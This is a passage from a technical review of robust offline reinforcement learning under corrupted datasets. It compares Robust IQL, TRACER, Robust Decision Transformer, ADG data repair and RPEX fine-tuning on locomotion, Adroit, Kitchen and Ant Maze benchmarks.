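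Next-state corruption can make σ grow. The targets then include V at states unlike any in the data, where its values may be extreme, and the two Q-functions may disagree more as those values do become extreme. If the disagreement increases by more than about 1.8% of the shortfall, each round of bootstrapping enlarges the shortfall and the values never settle. This calculation is an inference, but it matches what Yang and colleagues saw on Hopper, where taking the minimum steadily lowered IQL's Q-values. The single Q-function learned something closer to an average and avoided this decline.

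### Replacing the minimum with a quantile

Robust IQL trains K Q-functions and sorts their estimates for each record from lowest to highest. For a chosen α between 0 and 1, it takes the value at position

1 + α(K − 1)

in the sorted list. If the position falls between two estimates, it interpolates between them in a straight line. With five Q-functions, α = 0.25 gives position 2, the second-lowest estimate. Setting α = 0.1 gives position 1.4, which is 40% of the way from the lowest estimate to the second-lowest. The minimum corresponds to α = 0 and the median to α = 0.5. With K = 2 and α = 0, the rule is the same as plain IQL's.

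Suppose V(s) is 10 and β is 3, and two records each have five estimates with a mean of 11. The estimates are 10.8, 10.9, 11, 11.1 and 11.2 for the intact record, and 9, 10, 11, 12 and 13 for the corrupted one. The policy would use the weights below to copy each action.

| Rule | Intact record: estimate | Intact record: weight | Corrupted record: estimate | Corrupted record: weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
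| Mean, or α = 0.5 | 11 | 20 | 11 | 20 |
| α = 0.25 | 10.9 | 15 | 10 | 1 |
| α = 0.1 | 10.84 | 12 | 9.4 | 0.17 |
| Minimum (α = 0) | 10.8 | 11 | 9 | 0.05 |

At α = 0.25, the corrupted record keeps 5% of its weight and the intact one keeps about three quarters. Using the minimum instead removes nearly all of the corrupted record's weight, but it also cuts the intact record's weight almost in half.

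The quantile also lowers V, because V fits an expectile to the same estimates. If V fit only these two records at τ = 0.7, it would be 11 with the means, 10.63 at α = 0.25 and 10.26 with the minimum. This lowers the targets for transitions into similar states, so a doubtful record makes earlier actions look slightly worse too.

These two effects can offset each other. If every record near a state has the same penalty, the estimates and V fall together, so the copying weights barely change. The quantile therefore protects the policy best where intact and corrupted records are mixed.

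More Q-functions or a smaller α make the penalty larger. The table shows the average penalty for independent, normally distributed estimates, as a multiple of their standard deviation σ:

| Number of Q-functions | α = 0 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K = 2 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0 |
| K = 3 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0 |
| K = 5 | 1.16 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 |

Robust IQL can therefore penalize disagreement among Q-functions more than plain IQL does. With five Q-functions and α = 0.25, the penalty is slightly smaller than the one from plain IQL's minimum of two, but with α = 0.1 it is considerably larger.

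### Penalizing records instead of unseen actions

EDAC and MSG use low ensemble estimates to discourage the policy from choosing unseen actions. Robust IQL evaluates its ensemble only at recorded state-action pairs, so its low estimates penalize records on which the Q-functions disagree.

Yang and colleagues measured the penalty, the gap between the ensemble's mean and its quantile, and found that it was larger for the corrupted part of a dataset than for the clean part. This supports using disagreement within the ensemble as a warning sign of corruption, but Xu and Chen caution that corrupted data may not always produce high uncertainty.

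Targeted reward poisoning is a likely exception, because its false rewards are consistent enough for the Q-functions to agree on the wrong value. The quantile may also suppress an accurate record of a rare, excellent action, because the data contain few similar records and the Q-functions may disagree about its value. No published test of Robust IQL measures how often either error occurs.

### The full algorithm

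Robust IQL first normalizes all the states and next states in the dataset. It then repeats four steps, each time with a new random batch of 256 transitions:

1. Compute Q_α(s, a), the α-quantile of the K estimates, for each record in the batch.
2. Update V to reduce the same expectile loss as in IQL, with the quantile in place of the minimum: L_V = E[L(Q_α(s, a) − V(s))].
3. Update each Q-function separately to reduce its own Huber loss H, which limits the influence of extreme targets: L_Q = E[H(r + γV(s') − Qᵢ(s, a))], for i from 1 to K.
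4. Update the policy by weighted copying: L_π = E[exp(β(Q_α(s, a) − V(s))) ‖a − π(s)‖²].

The quantile does not appear in L_Q. All K Q-functions train toward the same target, and the penalty affects them only through V. The critic still trains only on recorded actions, and the policy does not affect it.

The main experiments keep τ = 0.7 and β = 3, the values IQL uses for locomotion, and train for three million steps. The policy in these experiments outputs a single action. Yang and colleagues also tried a Gaussian policy with all four items corrupted, each in 10% of the records. The Gaussian policy sometimes did better than the single-action policy for Robust IQL, with less variation between seeds.

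### Scores and training time

On the medium-replay datasets with 30% of the records corrupted, Robust IQL averaged 60.0 under random corruption, compared with 43.6 for IQL. Under adversarial corruption, it averaged 56.2, compared with 33.1. The next table gives the published scores for each kind of corruption, averaged over HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Hopper.

| Corrupted item | Random: IQL | Random: Robust IQL | Adversarial: IQL | Adversarial: Robust IQL |
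|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | 33.5 | 39.4 | 34.4 | 52.2 |
| Action | 63.3 | 72.7 | 31.0 | 53.8 |
| Reward | 59.1 | 70.5 | 57.8 | 65.0 |
| Next state | 18.6 | 57.6 | 9.3 | 54.0 |

Next-state corruption accounts for about 59% of the total gain under random corruption and 48% under adversarial. Excluding it, the average lead is about 9 points under random corruption and 16 under adversarial.

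Robust IQL scored 17.0% lower under random corruption than on clean data and 22.0% lower under adversarial corruption, while IQL scored 31.2% and 46.0% lower. Robust IQL also appears to do better than IQL on clean data. Dividing each average score by the share retained gives a clean score of roughly 72 for Robust IQL and a little over 60 for IQL, so perhaps half of the 16-point lead under random corruption does not come from resisting corruption. This estimate is rough because the percentages are themselves averages over tasks.

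On the medium-expert datasets with random corruption, Robust IQL averaged 95.3 and IQL 81.5. But in Xu and Chen's rerun, which left out next-state corruption, Robust IQL had a higher average than IQL only under adversarial corruption.

A single training run takes only slightly longer with Robust IQL than with IQL. On Hopper, 1,000 training steps took 9.2 seconds with Robust IQL, compared with 8.7 for IQL, 14.1 for EDAC, 22.8 for CQL and 28.9 for Decision Transformer. A full run of three million steps therefore takes about 7.7 hours, less than half an hour longer than IQL.

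### What each component contributes

Yang and colleagues tested Robust IQL on Walker2d and Hopper with each of its three components removed in turn. They corrupted all four items, each in a separately chosen 20% of the records, so about 59% of the records had at least one corrupted item. Every removal lowered the average score, and removing the Huber loss lowered it most.

They then repeated the test with one kind of corruption at a time. The quantile helped more with corrupted observations and actions than with corrupted rewards and next states, the reverse of the pattern for the Huber loss. The version without the quantile went back to IQL's minimum of two Q-functions, so the test measures the quantile's benefit over that minimum, not over a single Q-function.

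The kinds of corruption may differ because of where each false item enters the critic. A false observation or action can move a record to an unusual state-action pair, where few other records constrain the Q-functions, so they may disagree more about it than about other records. A false reward or next state leaves the pair unchanged, so the Q-functions give the record about the same value as its intact neighbors and are not especially likely to disagree about it. This explanation is an inference, as Yang and colleagues do not explain the pattern.

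The result for next states is still a little awkward, because the runaway values under that attack were the main reason to replace the minimum. The Huber loss may already prevent most of the runaway by limiting the effect of extreme targets on Q. The Q-functions in the ensemble would then disagree less, making the minimum less dangerous.

### Choosing among 24 combinations

Robust IQL adds three hyperparameters to IQL: the number of Q-functions K, the quantile α and the Huber threshold δ. Yang and colleagues searched 24 combinations, with K set to 3 or 5, α to 0.1, 0.25 or 0.5, and δ to 0.1, 0.5, 1 or 3. They listed a separate choice for each pair of task and attack, and the 24 locomotion pairs at the main corruption scale use 11 different combinations. IQL used τ = 0.7 and β = 3 throughout.

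By the earlier calculation, the chosen values make Robust IQL penalize disagreement more than plain IQL does in 9 of the 24 settings and slightly less in 13. In the other two, both Hopper with corrupted next states, Robust IQL takes the median, which imposes no average penalty. Plain IQL's values diverged in those two settings.

The best values of α and δ depend on which items are corrupted, so a user who does not know this would have trouble choosing them. With all four items corrupted, α = 0.1 worked best, but Yang and colleagues recommend a larger value, such as 0.25, if only next states are corrupted. Zhang and colleagues' impossibility result for unknown corruption rates suggests that this difficulty is not unique to Robust IQL.

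The alternative is to try the combinations and keep the best. Yang and colleagues do not state how they chose the best ones, but the only performance measure they describe is the score in the clean simulator. Running ten episodes for each of 24 policies takes up to 240,000 steps in that simulator, which is comparable to the size of some of the datasets, and offline learning is meant to make such interaction unnecessary. The search also takes about 184 hours of training per seed, far more than the half hour that Robust IQL adds to one run.

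Selecting the best of many noisy scores also inflates the result. If all 24 combinations were equally good and chance typically moved each one's average by 5 points, as it plausibly could on the noisier Hopper tasks, the winner would look almost 10 points better than it was. This could account for some of the smaller gains, but not for the 60-point gain on Walker2d with corrupted next states.

Researchers have proposed ways to account for this online testing. *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work* (2021) recommends reporting performance as a function of how many policies the user can test online, because the ranking of methods can depend on that number. In its reanalysis of earlier results, the ranking of two offline methods, CRR and BREMEN, reversed once the budget reached eight evaluations. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines a method as an algorithm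 together with a range for each setting that is the same for every dataset. It then simulates a user who has a limited number of episodes to find the best policy.

Robust IQL nearly meets that definition, since the same 24 combinations apply to all the locomotion tasks, though one Ant Maze setting uses a δ of 0.05, outside the listed range. Yang and colleagues did not report how the method's score depends on the testing budget, or how one fixed combination scores across all 24 locomotion settings. The natural candidate is K = 5, α = 0.1 and δ = 1, which did best or nearly best when all four items were corrupt. Yang and colleagues note that the Gaussian policy needs less tuning, while the single-action policy can score higher on average at high corruption rates with careful tuning.

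### TRACER: weighting records by uncertainty

A separate team, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-based Offline Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Robustness under Diverse Data Corruptions*, built a method called TRACER on top of Robust IQL. It keeps the Huber loss, the quantile over five critics, the expectile loss and weighted copying. It makes three additions:

- Each critic predicts a distribution of possible returns for a record instead of a single number. In practice it produces 32 values per record.
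- Three extra networks reconstruct the state, the action and the reward, each from the other items and the predicted return. The critic then learns to give similar values to a record and to the same record with one item replaced by its reconstruction.
- TRACER measures how spread out each predicted distribution is, using its entropy H, and multiplies the record's reconstruction loss by 1/exp(H).

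The reconstruction relies on constraints among the items in a record. If a robot's state, reward and predicted return all suggest a hard push, a recorded gentle push may be corrupted. Next states have no reconstruction network of their own and enter only through the critic's targets.

If a record's returns are spread evenly over a range, exp(H) equals the width of that range, so doubling the width halves the record's entropy weight (apart from a rescaling within each batch). Robust IQL reduces a doubtful record's influence by lowering its value, whereas TRACER also makes the critic learn less from it. The published policy loss contains no entropy weight, so the policy still depends on the quantile to reduce the influence of false records.

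To check whether entropy identifies corruption, Yang, Wang and colleagues repeatedly compared 32 corrupted records with 32 clean ones. As training went on, the corrupted group had the higher average entropy more often, though with large swings. Comparing group averages is easier than judging single records. If corrupted records had entropies only 0.3 standard deviations higher on average, the corrupted group would have the higher average about 88% of the time, but a single corrupted record would have higher entropy than a single clean one only about 58% of the time.

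### TRACER against Robust IQL

The main test corrupted all four items in the medium-replay records, each in a separately chosen 30% of the records, so about 76% of the records contained at least one corrupted item.

| Task | Corruption | IQL | Robust IQL | TRACER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Random | 24.8 | 29.9 | 33.0 |
| Walker2d | Random | 12.4 | 17.4 | 23.6 |
| Hopper | Random | 25.3 | 22.5 | 28.8 |
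| HalfCheetah | Adversarial | 11.1 | 17.9 | 19.7 |
| Walker2d | Adversarial | 16.6 | 9.2 | 17.2 |
| Hopper | Adversarial | 19.6 | 24.7 | 24.8 |
| Average | | 18.3 | 20.3 | 24.5 |

TRACER had the highest score in all six settings, but some of its leads are tiny, and behavior cloning averaged 16.0 without a critic. Robust IQL's lead over plain IQL shrank to 2 points, and it fell behind in two settings. Yang and colleagues had found a large and consistent lead for Robust IQL in their own tests with all four items corrupted at rates of 10% and 20%. The difference may be due to the higher corruption rate here or to the choice of hyperparameters, since the original paper lists no tuned combination for this test.

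The corruption rate clearly affects TRACER's performance. On Hopper with random corruption, TRACER scored 79.6 and Robust IQL 43.9 when each item was corrupted in 10% of the records. At 30% the scores were 28.8 and 22.5, and at 50% they were 19.7 and 15.6. TRACER's advantage is therefore largest when most records are intact and give the critic a sound basis for recognizing the corrupted ones.

TRACER's best results came from expert data. On the medium-expert datasets with all four items randomly corrupted at the 30% rate, it scored 47.0 on Walker2d and 55.5 on Hopper. Robust IQL scored 23.6 and 3.9, and IQL scored 20.6 and 1.4.

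With only one item corrupted, the two methods score nearly the same. TRACER averaged 61.1 to Robust IQL's 60.0 under random corruption, and 58.1 to 56.2 under adversarial corruption. Yang, Wang and colleagues count 18 wins for TRACER in 24 settings, but two of these are ties in the published scores.

TRACER is also sensitive to tuning. On Hopper with adversarial rewards, changing only the Huber threshold from 1 to 0.01 raised its score from 51.3 to 82.2 in a test with two seeds. This increase is larger than almost any gap between TRACER and Robust IQL.

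To test whether predicting distributions would be enough, Yang, Wang and colleagues gave Robust IQL distributional critics but no reconstruction networks. TRACER did better on Walker2d, the only task in this comparison, with all four items randomly corrupted. They also found that removing the entropy weight lowered TRACER's performance.

TRACER also has a theoretical bound, under assumptions similar to those for IQL. Its corruption term has a finite limit however much the corruption increases, but at γ = 0.99 that limit is at least 200 times the highest possible value, so the bound gives no usable guarantee either. TRACER takes about 19.4 seconds per 1,000 steps, roughly twice as long as Robust IQL.

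Even with a perfect detector, deleting corrupted records leaves less data for training. *ADG* tested the effect of this loss by corrupting the states in the medium-replay datasets and then deleting every corrupted record before training. Neither IQL nor Robust IQL fully recovered the performance it had reached with the original clean data, and the shortfall was greatest when the dataset was small.

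## Small datasets, sparse-reward mazes and online fine-tuning

The locomotion tests suited Robust IQL because they supplied hundreds of thousands of transitions, gave a reward at almost every step, and stopped after offline training. Other experiments have removed these conditions, and some have also corrupted the dataset in a different way.

### A tenth of the data

*Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling* used a random 10% of the trajectories in the medium-replay datasets, which left 20,000 to 33,000 transitions for each body. In the Adroit tasks, where a simulated hand opens a door, hammers a nail or moves a ball, it used 1% of the expert data, or 50 demonstrations per task. In Kitchen, where a robot arm operates household objects, it used the full datasets because they were already small. One of the three has only 19 trajectories.

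Each run corrupted 30% of the states, actions or rewards at a scale of 1. The three task columns below are averages under random corruption.

| Method | Locomotion (10%) | Kitchen | Adroit (1%) | All tasks, random | All tasks, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 9.1 | 25.3 | 58.9 | 31.1 | 25.5 |
| Robust IQL | 13.7 | 35.4 | 38.9 | 29.3 | 30.1 |
| Decision Transformer | 21.2 | 33.6 | 80.6 | 45.1 | 41.7 |
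| Robust Decision Transformer | 28.0 | 47.3 | 98.2 | 57.8 | 54.3 |

Under random corruption, Robust IQL averaged slightly less than behavior cloning because it scored lower on Adroit. It beat behavior cloning on the other two task groups and slightly beat Decision Transformer on Kitchen. Under adversarial corruption, it beat behavior cloning overall, and more than 90% of that lead came from corrupted actions, where it scored 19.2 to behavior cloning's 6.3. CQL and UWMSG averaged less than 5 under both kinds of corruption.

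The type of data matters as well as the amount. When the "medium" and "expert" locomotion datasets were also cut to about 20,000 transitions each, Robust IQL matched Decision Transformer on the medium data, 35.1 to 34.8, and trailed it on the expert data, 27.6 to 32.3.

### Why a critic needs more records than a copier

IQL tolerates false rewards because it averages over similar transitions. Under the random reward attack, the average of 100 similar rewards is typically off by about 1. With a tenth of the data, only 10 of those transitions remain and the typical error is about 3, as large as the true reward in the earlier example. Bootstrapping adds up these errors over many steps. Behavior cloning doesn't use rewards, so corrupting them doesn't affect it. On Adroit with corrupted rewards, behavior cloning scored 69.7 and Robust IQL scored 39.1.

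Noisy value estimates also reduce how much the policy learns from demonstrations. If the errors in the advantage are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, weighted copying of the full dataset is about as effective as unweighted copying of a fraction exp(−β²σ²) of the records. At β = 3 and σ = 0.3, 50 demonstrations are equivalent to about 22. Expert data contains few bad actions for the weights to remove, so weighting does little to offset this loss. The effect would be negligible at β = 0.5, the original IQL setting for the robot hand, so its importance here depends on which β the test used. This calculation is an inference from the policy loss.

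The locomotion scores are only weak evidence that the critic is at fault. On the full datasets, Robust IQL averaged 47.0, Decision Transformer 48.9 and behavior cloning 26.6. Cutting the data to 10% lowered Robust IQL's score by 71%, but it also lowered behavior cloning's by 66% and Decision Transformer's by 57%.

Another experiment suggests that the policy network was part of the problem. The researchers replaced Robust IQL's policy network with the kind of transformer that Decision Transformer uses and left the value networks unchanged. Overall performance rose considerably, most of all on Adroit, but remained below that of Robust Decision Transformer. Since the value networks were the same, poor value estimates can't fully explain why the original Robust IQL did worse. The transformer is larger than the original policy network and can also use earlier states, and the experiment doesn't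 show how much each difference helped.

IQL can also do well with a modest dataset if the records are accurate. In *Synthetic Monitoring Environments for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), IQL learned from 50,000 transitions collected by a noisy policy. At the highest noise level and the lowest task complexity, its average return was 0.912, compared with 0.836 for the policy that collected the data. Behavior cloning only reproduced the noisy behavior. In some other configurations, neither method matched the dataset's average.

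### Corrupting trajectories instead of separate records

Yang and colleagues corrupted s and s' independently, but the small-dataset experiments store each state only once. Corrupting a state therefore changes both the transition that leads into it and the one that starts from it, and leaves no intact copy from which to simply restore it. With 30% of states corrupted, 51% of transitions (1 − 0.7²) contain at least one corrupted state.

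The losses suggest that this has one advantage for IQL. A false next state is now also the starting state of the following record, so training fits V there instead of relying on extrapolation. The following record still has the true action and reward, and usually the true next state. V at the false state can therefore come close to the value of the true state, making the target that uses it roughly correct.

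The published scores fit this inference. IQL scored 1.3 on Hopper when next states were corrupted independently. *ADG* reports a score of 47.6 for IQL on the full Hopper dataset when trajectory states were corrupted at the same rate and scale. That is close to the 52.0 that Yang and colleagues found when they corrupted only observations. Training length may explain part of the gap between 1.3 and 47.6, because the collapse appeared after two or three million steps and the small-dataset researchers trained such baselines for one million.

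If the inference is right, it weakens the case for Robust IQL on datasets that store each state once, because roughly half of Robust IQL's lead over IQL in the original test came from next-state corruption. Across the 12 tasks in *ADG*, IQL averaged 24.9 and Robust IQL averaged 24.7 under random corruption of trajectory states.

### Robust Decision Transformer

Robust Decision Transformer predicts rewards as well as actions, and adds three defenses to the original model:

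- During training, it randomly drops some of the internal features that represent each state, action and return, so that the network does not rely too much on any one of them.
- It gives less weight to records whose action or reward it predicts badly.
- Halfway through training, it starts to replace actions or rewards that differ greatly from its predictions with the predictions themselves.

Unlike IQL's weights, the second defense can filter out false actions with good outcomes. It weights each recorded action by exp(−βₐδ²), where δ is the distance between the recorded action and the predicted one. In the earlier example, 70% of the labels are 0.4 and the other 30% are −0.1, and IQL's policy learns 0.25. If the prediction starts at 0.25 and βₐ = 30, the setting for Kitchen, the correct labels get a weight of 0.51 and the false ones 0.03. The weighted mean moves to 0.39, which lowers the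 weight of the false labels further, and the prediction settles at almost exactly 0.4. With βₐ = 1, the setting for locomotion, the prediction only reaches about 0.26.

Under adversarial action corruption, Robust Decision Transformer averaged 45.3, compared with 22.1 for Decision Transformer and 19.2 for Robust IQL. The weighting rule helps much less on its own. Adding it to behavior cloning raised the average over all tasks from 31.1 to 33.7 under random corruption and from 25.5 to 27.7 under adversarial corruption.

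The replacement step was fairly accurate in a test with corrupted actions. By the halfway point, 80% to 90% of the actions it flagged were corrupted. However, the main experiments replaced actions only when actions were corrupted and rewards only when rewards were, so a user would need to know which of the two was corrupted. The method also leaves corrupted states in place. A Kitchen state has 60 dimensions, and when the researchers tried to predict and correct states, performance fell.

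### Repairing the dataset before training

*ADG* repairs states too, using diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. In ordinary training, the researchers add random noise to examples and teach a network to predict that noise. This works badly on a partly corrupted dataset because the network learns to treat the corrupted examples as genuine. ADG avoids this by using two networks:

1. It trains a detector on the whole dataset, but only with heavy added noise. If the corruption has a variance of 1/3 and the added noise has a variance of 9, a corrupted example has a total noise variance of 9.33 and a clean one 9. The two are then hard to tell apart, so the detector has little opportunity to learn the corruption.
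2. The detector estimates how much noise each record contains, using the neighboring steps of the trajectory as context. ADG flags the records with estimates above a threshold.
3. It trains a second diffusion model on the remaining records and uses it to clean the flagged ones. Any offline method can then train on the repaired dataset.

The test covered the full locomotion datasets, the 10% versions, Kitchen and Adroit. The table gives average scores before and after repair.

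| Corruption | IQL | Robust IQL |
|---|---|---|
| Random, states only | 24.9 → 37.4 | 24.7 → 40.2 |
| Random, states, actions and rewards | 19.0 → 34.0 | 22.9 → 37.0 |
| Adversarial, states only | 32.2 → 37.9 | 31.1 → 39.4 |
| Adversarial, states, actions and rewards | 33.6 → 42.0 | 27.5 → 39.4 |

In every row, plain IQL on repaired data beat Robust IQL on unrepaired data. Some of the largest gains were on Kitchen, where repair raised IQL's score from 0.8 to 37.5 on one of the three datasets when states, actions and rewards were randomly corrupted. The gains were smaller under adversarial corruption, and repair did not help IQL on the reduced Hopper dataset with adversarially corrupted states (20.0 before, 19.9 after).

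Repairing the data did not close the gap with the sequence models. With random state corruption, Robust Decision Transformer averaged 51.9 on unrepaired data, and repair raised the ordinary Decision Transformer from 45.0 to 58.3.

A strict detection threshold leaves too few records to train the second model, while a loose one lets too many corrupted records through. On Walker2d, thresholds of 0.1 and 0.2 worked about equally well, and 0.05 and 0.5 did worse. Xu and Chen point out that the repair step adds considerable computation. It also requires the records in their original order, so it would not suit a dataset that contains only shuffled transitions.

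### Mazes with a reward only at the goal

Yang and colleagues also tested Robust IQL on D4RL's Ant Maze tasks, where a four-legged robot gets a sparse reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. At γ = 0.99, a goal 300 steps away has a discounted value of only about 0.05, and the critic has to pass that small value back through every step. The agent also has to stitch together parts of different trajectories.

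The sparse-reward experiments used two medium and two large mazes, with 20% of the records randomly corrupted. The corruption scale was reduced to 0.3 for observations and next states because the methods proved more sensitive in these mazes. IQL averaged 19.4 over all 16 settings, Robust IQL 34.5 and CQL 5.2. Behavior cloning, Decision Transformer and EDAC scored 0 in every setting.

| Corrupted item | IQL, medium mazes | Robust IQL, medium mazes | IQL, large mazes | Robust IQL, large mazes |
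|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | 9.7 | 15.3 | 0.0 | 26.1 |
| Action | 64.6 | 63.5 | 33.4 | 32.1 |
| Reward | 10.4 | 42.0 | 0.9 | 24.0 |
| Next state | 34.1 | 52.5 | 2.1 | 20.8 |

IQL handles corrupted rewards far worse in the mazes than on the locomotion tasks, where it averaged 59.1. A false reward of 20 is small compared with a walking robot's values, but it is 20 times the only real reward in the maze and can make an arbitrary corridor look better than the goal. The Huber loss limits the influence of such a record, which probably explains much of Robust IQL's gain.

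Observation corruption remains the hardest kind for Robust IQL, with scores from 12.5 to 27.3 in the four mazes. The robot's position is part of its state, so even a small error may place the robot on the wrong side of a wall. The policy and the critic would then learn from an action that belongs in another corridor. Strangely, Robust IQL did better in the large mazes than in the medium ones under this corruption. Yang and colleagues do not explain the difference, which may come from chance or tuning the method separately for each maze and attack.

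### What behavior cloning's zero implies

Behavior cloning scored 0 even when only rewards or next states were corrupted. It uses neither, so corruption did not cause its zeros. Copying every recorded action equally does not solve these mazes.

The maze results limit the claim that supervised policy training is the key to IQL's robustness. When corruption makes the critic useless, IQL's weighted copying reduces roughly to behavior cloning, which scores about 36 points on HalfCheetah's replay data and 70 on the reduced Adroit data, but zero in the mazes. Any score IQL gets in a maze therefore depends on a critic that still ranks actions usefully.

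The results of the four attacks are consistent with this. IQL kept most of its performance when the actions were corrupted, which leaves the critic's targets intact. Under each of the other three attacks, it fell almost to zero in the large mazes. Decision Transformer's scores of zero also support this, because it too learns by supervised training but has no critic to join parts of different trajectories. The sequence models' advantage on small datasets does not extend to tasks that need this stitching.

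### Continuing to learn online

Offline training is often followed by a second stage in which the agent improves by acting in the world. *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* studies what happens when the data is corrupted in both stages. The researchers trained Robust IQL for two million steps on medium-replay data with 30% of the records corrupted. They then trained it online for another million steps, corrupting each new transition with a probability of 0.5. The corruption affected only the stored records, so the robot acted on true observations.

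Robust IQL's average score fell from 58.4 to 54.9 when it simply continued training. The drop came from four of the twelve settings, especially Hopper with corrupted observations, where the score fell from 78.3 to 29.2. Plain IQL started much lower but improved from 44.5 to 50.3.

The researchers attribute the poor results to the policies' heavy tails. The tails hardly matter in an offline test, but an agent samples its actions when it explores, so it sometimes takes bad ones from the tails. Robust IQL's policies had even heavier tails than IQL's.

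Their remedy builds on policy expansion (PEX), an existing method that freezes the offline policy and trains a second one beside it. At each step, both policies propose an action, and the agent chooses between them with probabilities proportional to exp(Q/T), where T is a temperature setting. Robust policy expansion (RPEX) adds a correction based on

w = (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / π(a | s)

Dividing by the action's probability makes the correction large for rare actions. If V is 1 and a policy proposes an action with a Q-value of 0.8 and a probability density of 0.01, w is −20. RPEX caps w at 100 because very large positive values are probably errors, but it lets w fall as low as −10,000.

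The derivation puts this correction inside the exponential, as exp(Q/T + κw), with κ = 0.1 and 1/T = 3 in the main experiments. If the other policy proposes a common action with a Q-value of 1.1 and a density of 1, PEX chooses the rare, poor action 29% of the time, and the corrected rule chooses it 5% of the time. The formula printed for the algorithm instead adds κw outside the exponential, which lowers the probability only to 25% in this example and gives a negative probability for a density of 0.001. Anyone reimplementing RPEX should check which version the code uses.

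The table averages the scores over the three bodies, starting from the same Robust IQL policies.

| Corrupted item | Before fine-tuning | Robust IQL continued | With PEX | With RPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | 43.4 | 22.5 | 30.8 | 42.0 |
| Action | 68.4 | 64.8 | 90.9 | 103.1 |
| Reward | 66.1 | 69.8 | 83.0 | 91.6 |
| Next state | 55.5 | 62.3 | 61.7 | 63.9 |
| Average | 58.4 | 54.9 | 66.6 | 75.2 |

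By these averages, RPEX scores about 12.9% higher than PEX, although the paper gives 13.6%. PEX alone accounts for 11.7 of the 20.3 points that RPEX gains over continued training.

Heavy tails do not fully explain the original decline. Corrupted rewards produced the heaviest tails in the Hopper policies, yet continued training with corrupted rewards slightly raised the average over the three bodies. The largest loss came with corrupted observations. The researchers also note that false observations distort the critic's training, which would affect learning even with perfect exploration.

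With corrupted observations, RPEX only roughly preserved the offline score. Part of its lead over PEX there may come from AlignIQL's weighting rule, which RPEX switched to for this attack and the PEX baseline did not use. The same uncertainty applies to a test in the large Ant Mazes with corrupted observations or next states. PEX left the average score almost unchanged, from 26.6 to 26.1, while RPEX raised it to 34.1. Most of that gain came from corrupted observations, where RPEX raised the scores in the two mazes from 23.3 to 35.3 and from 26.7 to 36.7.
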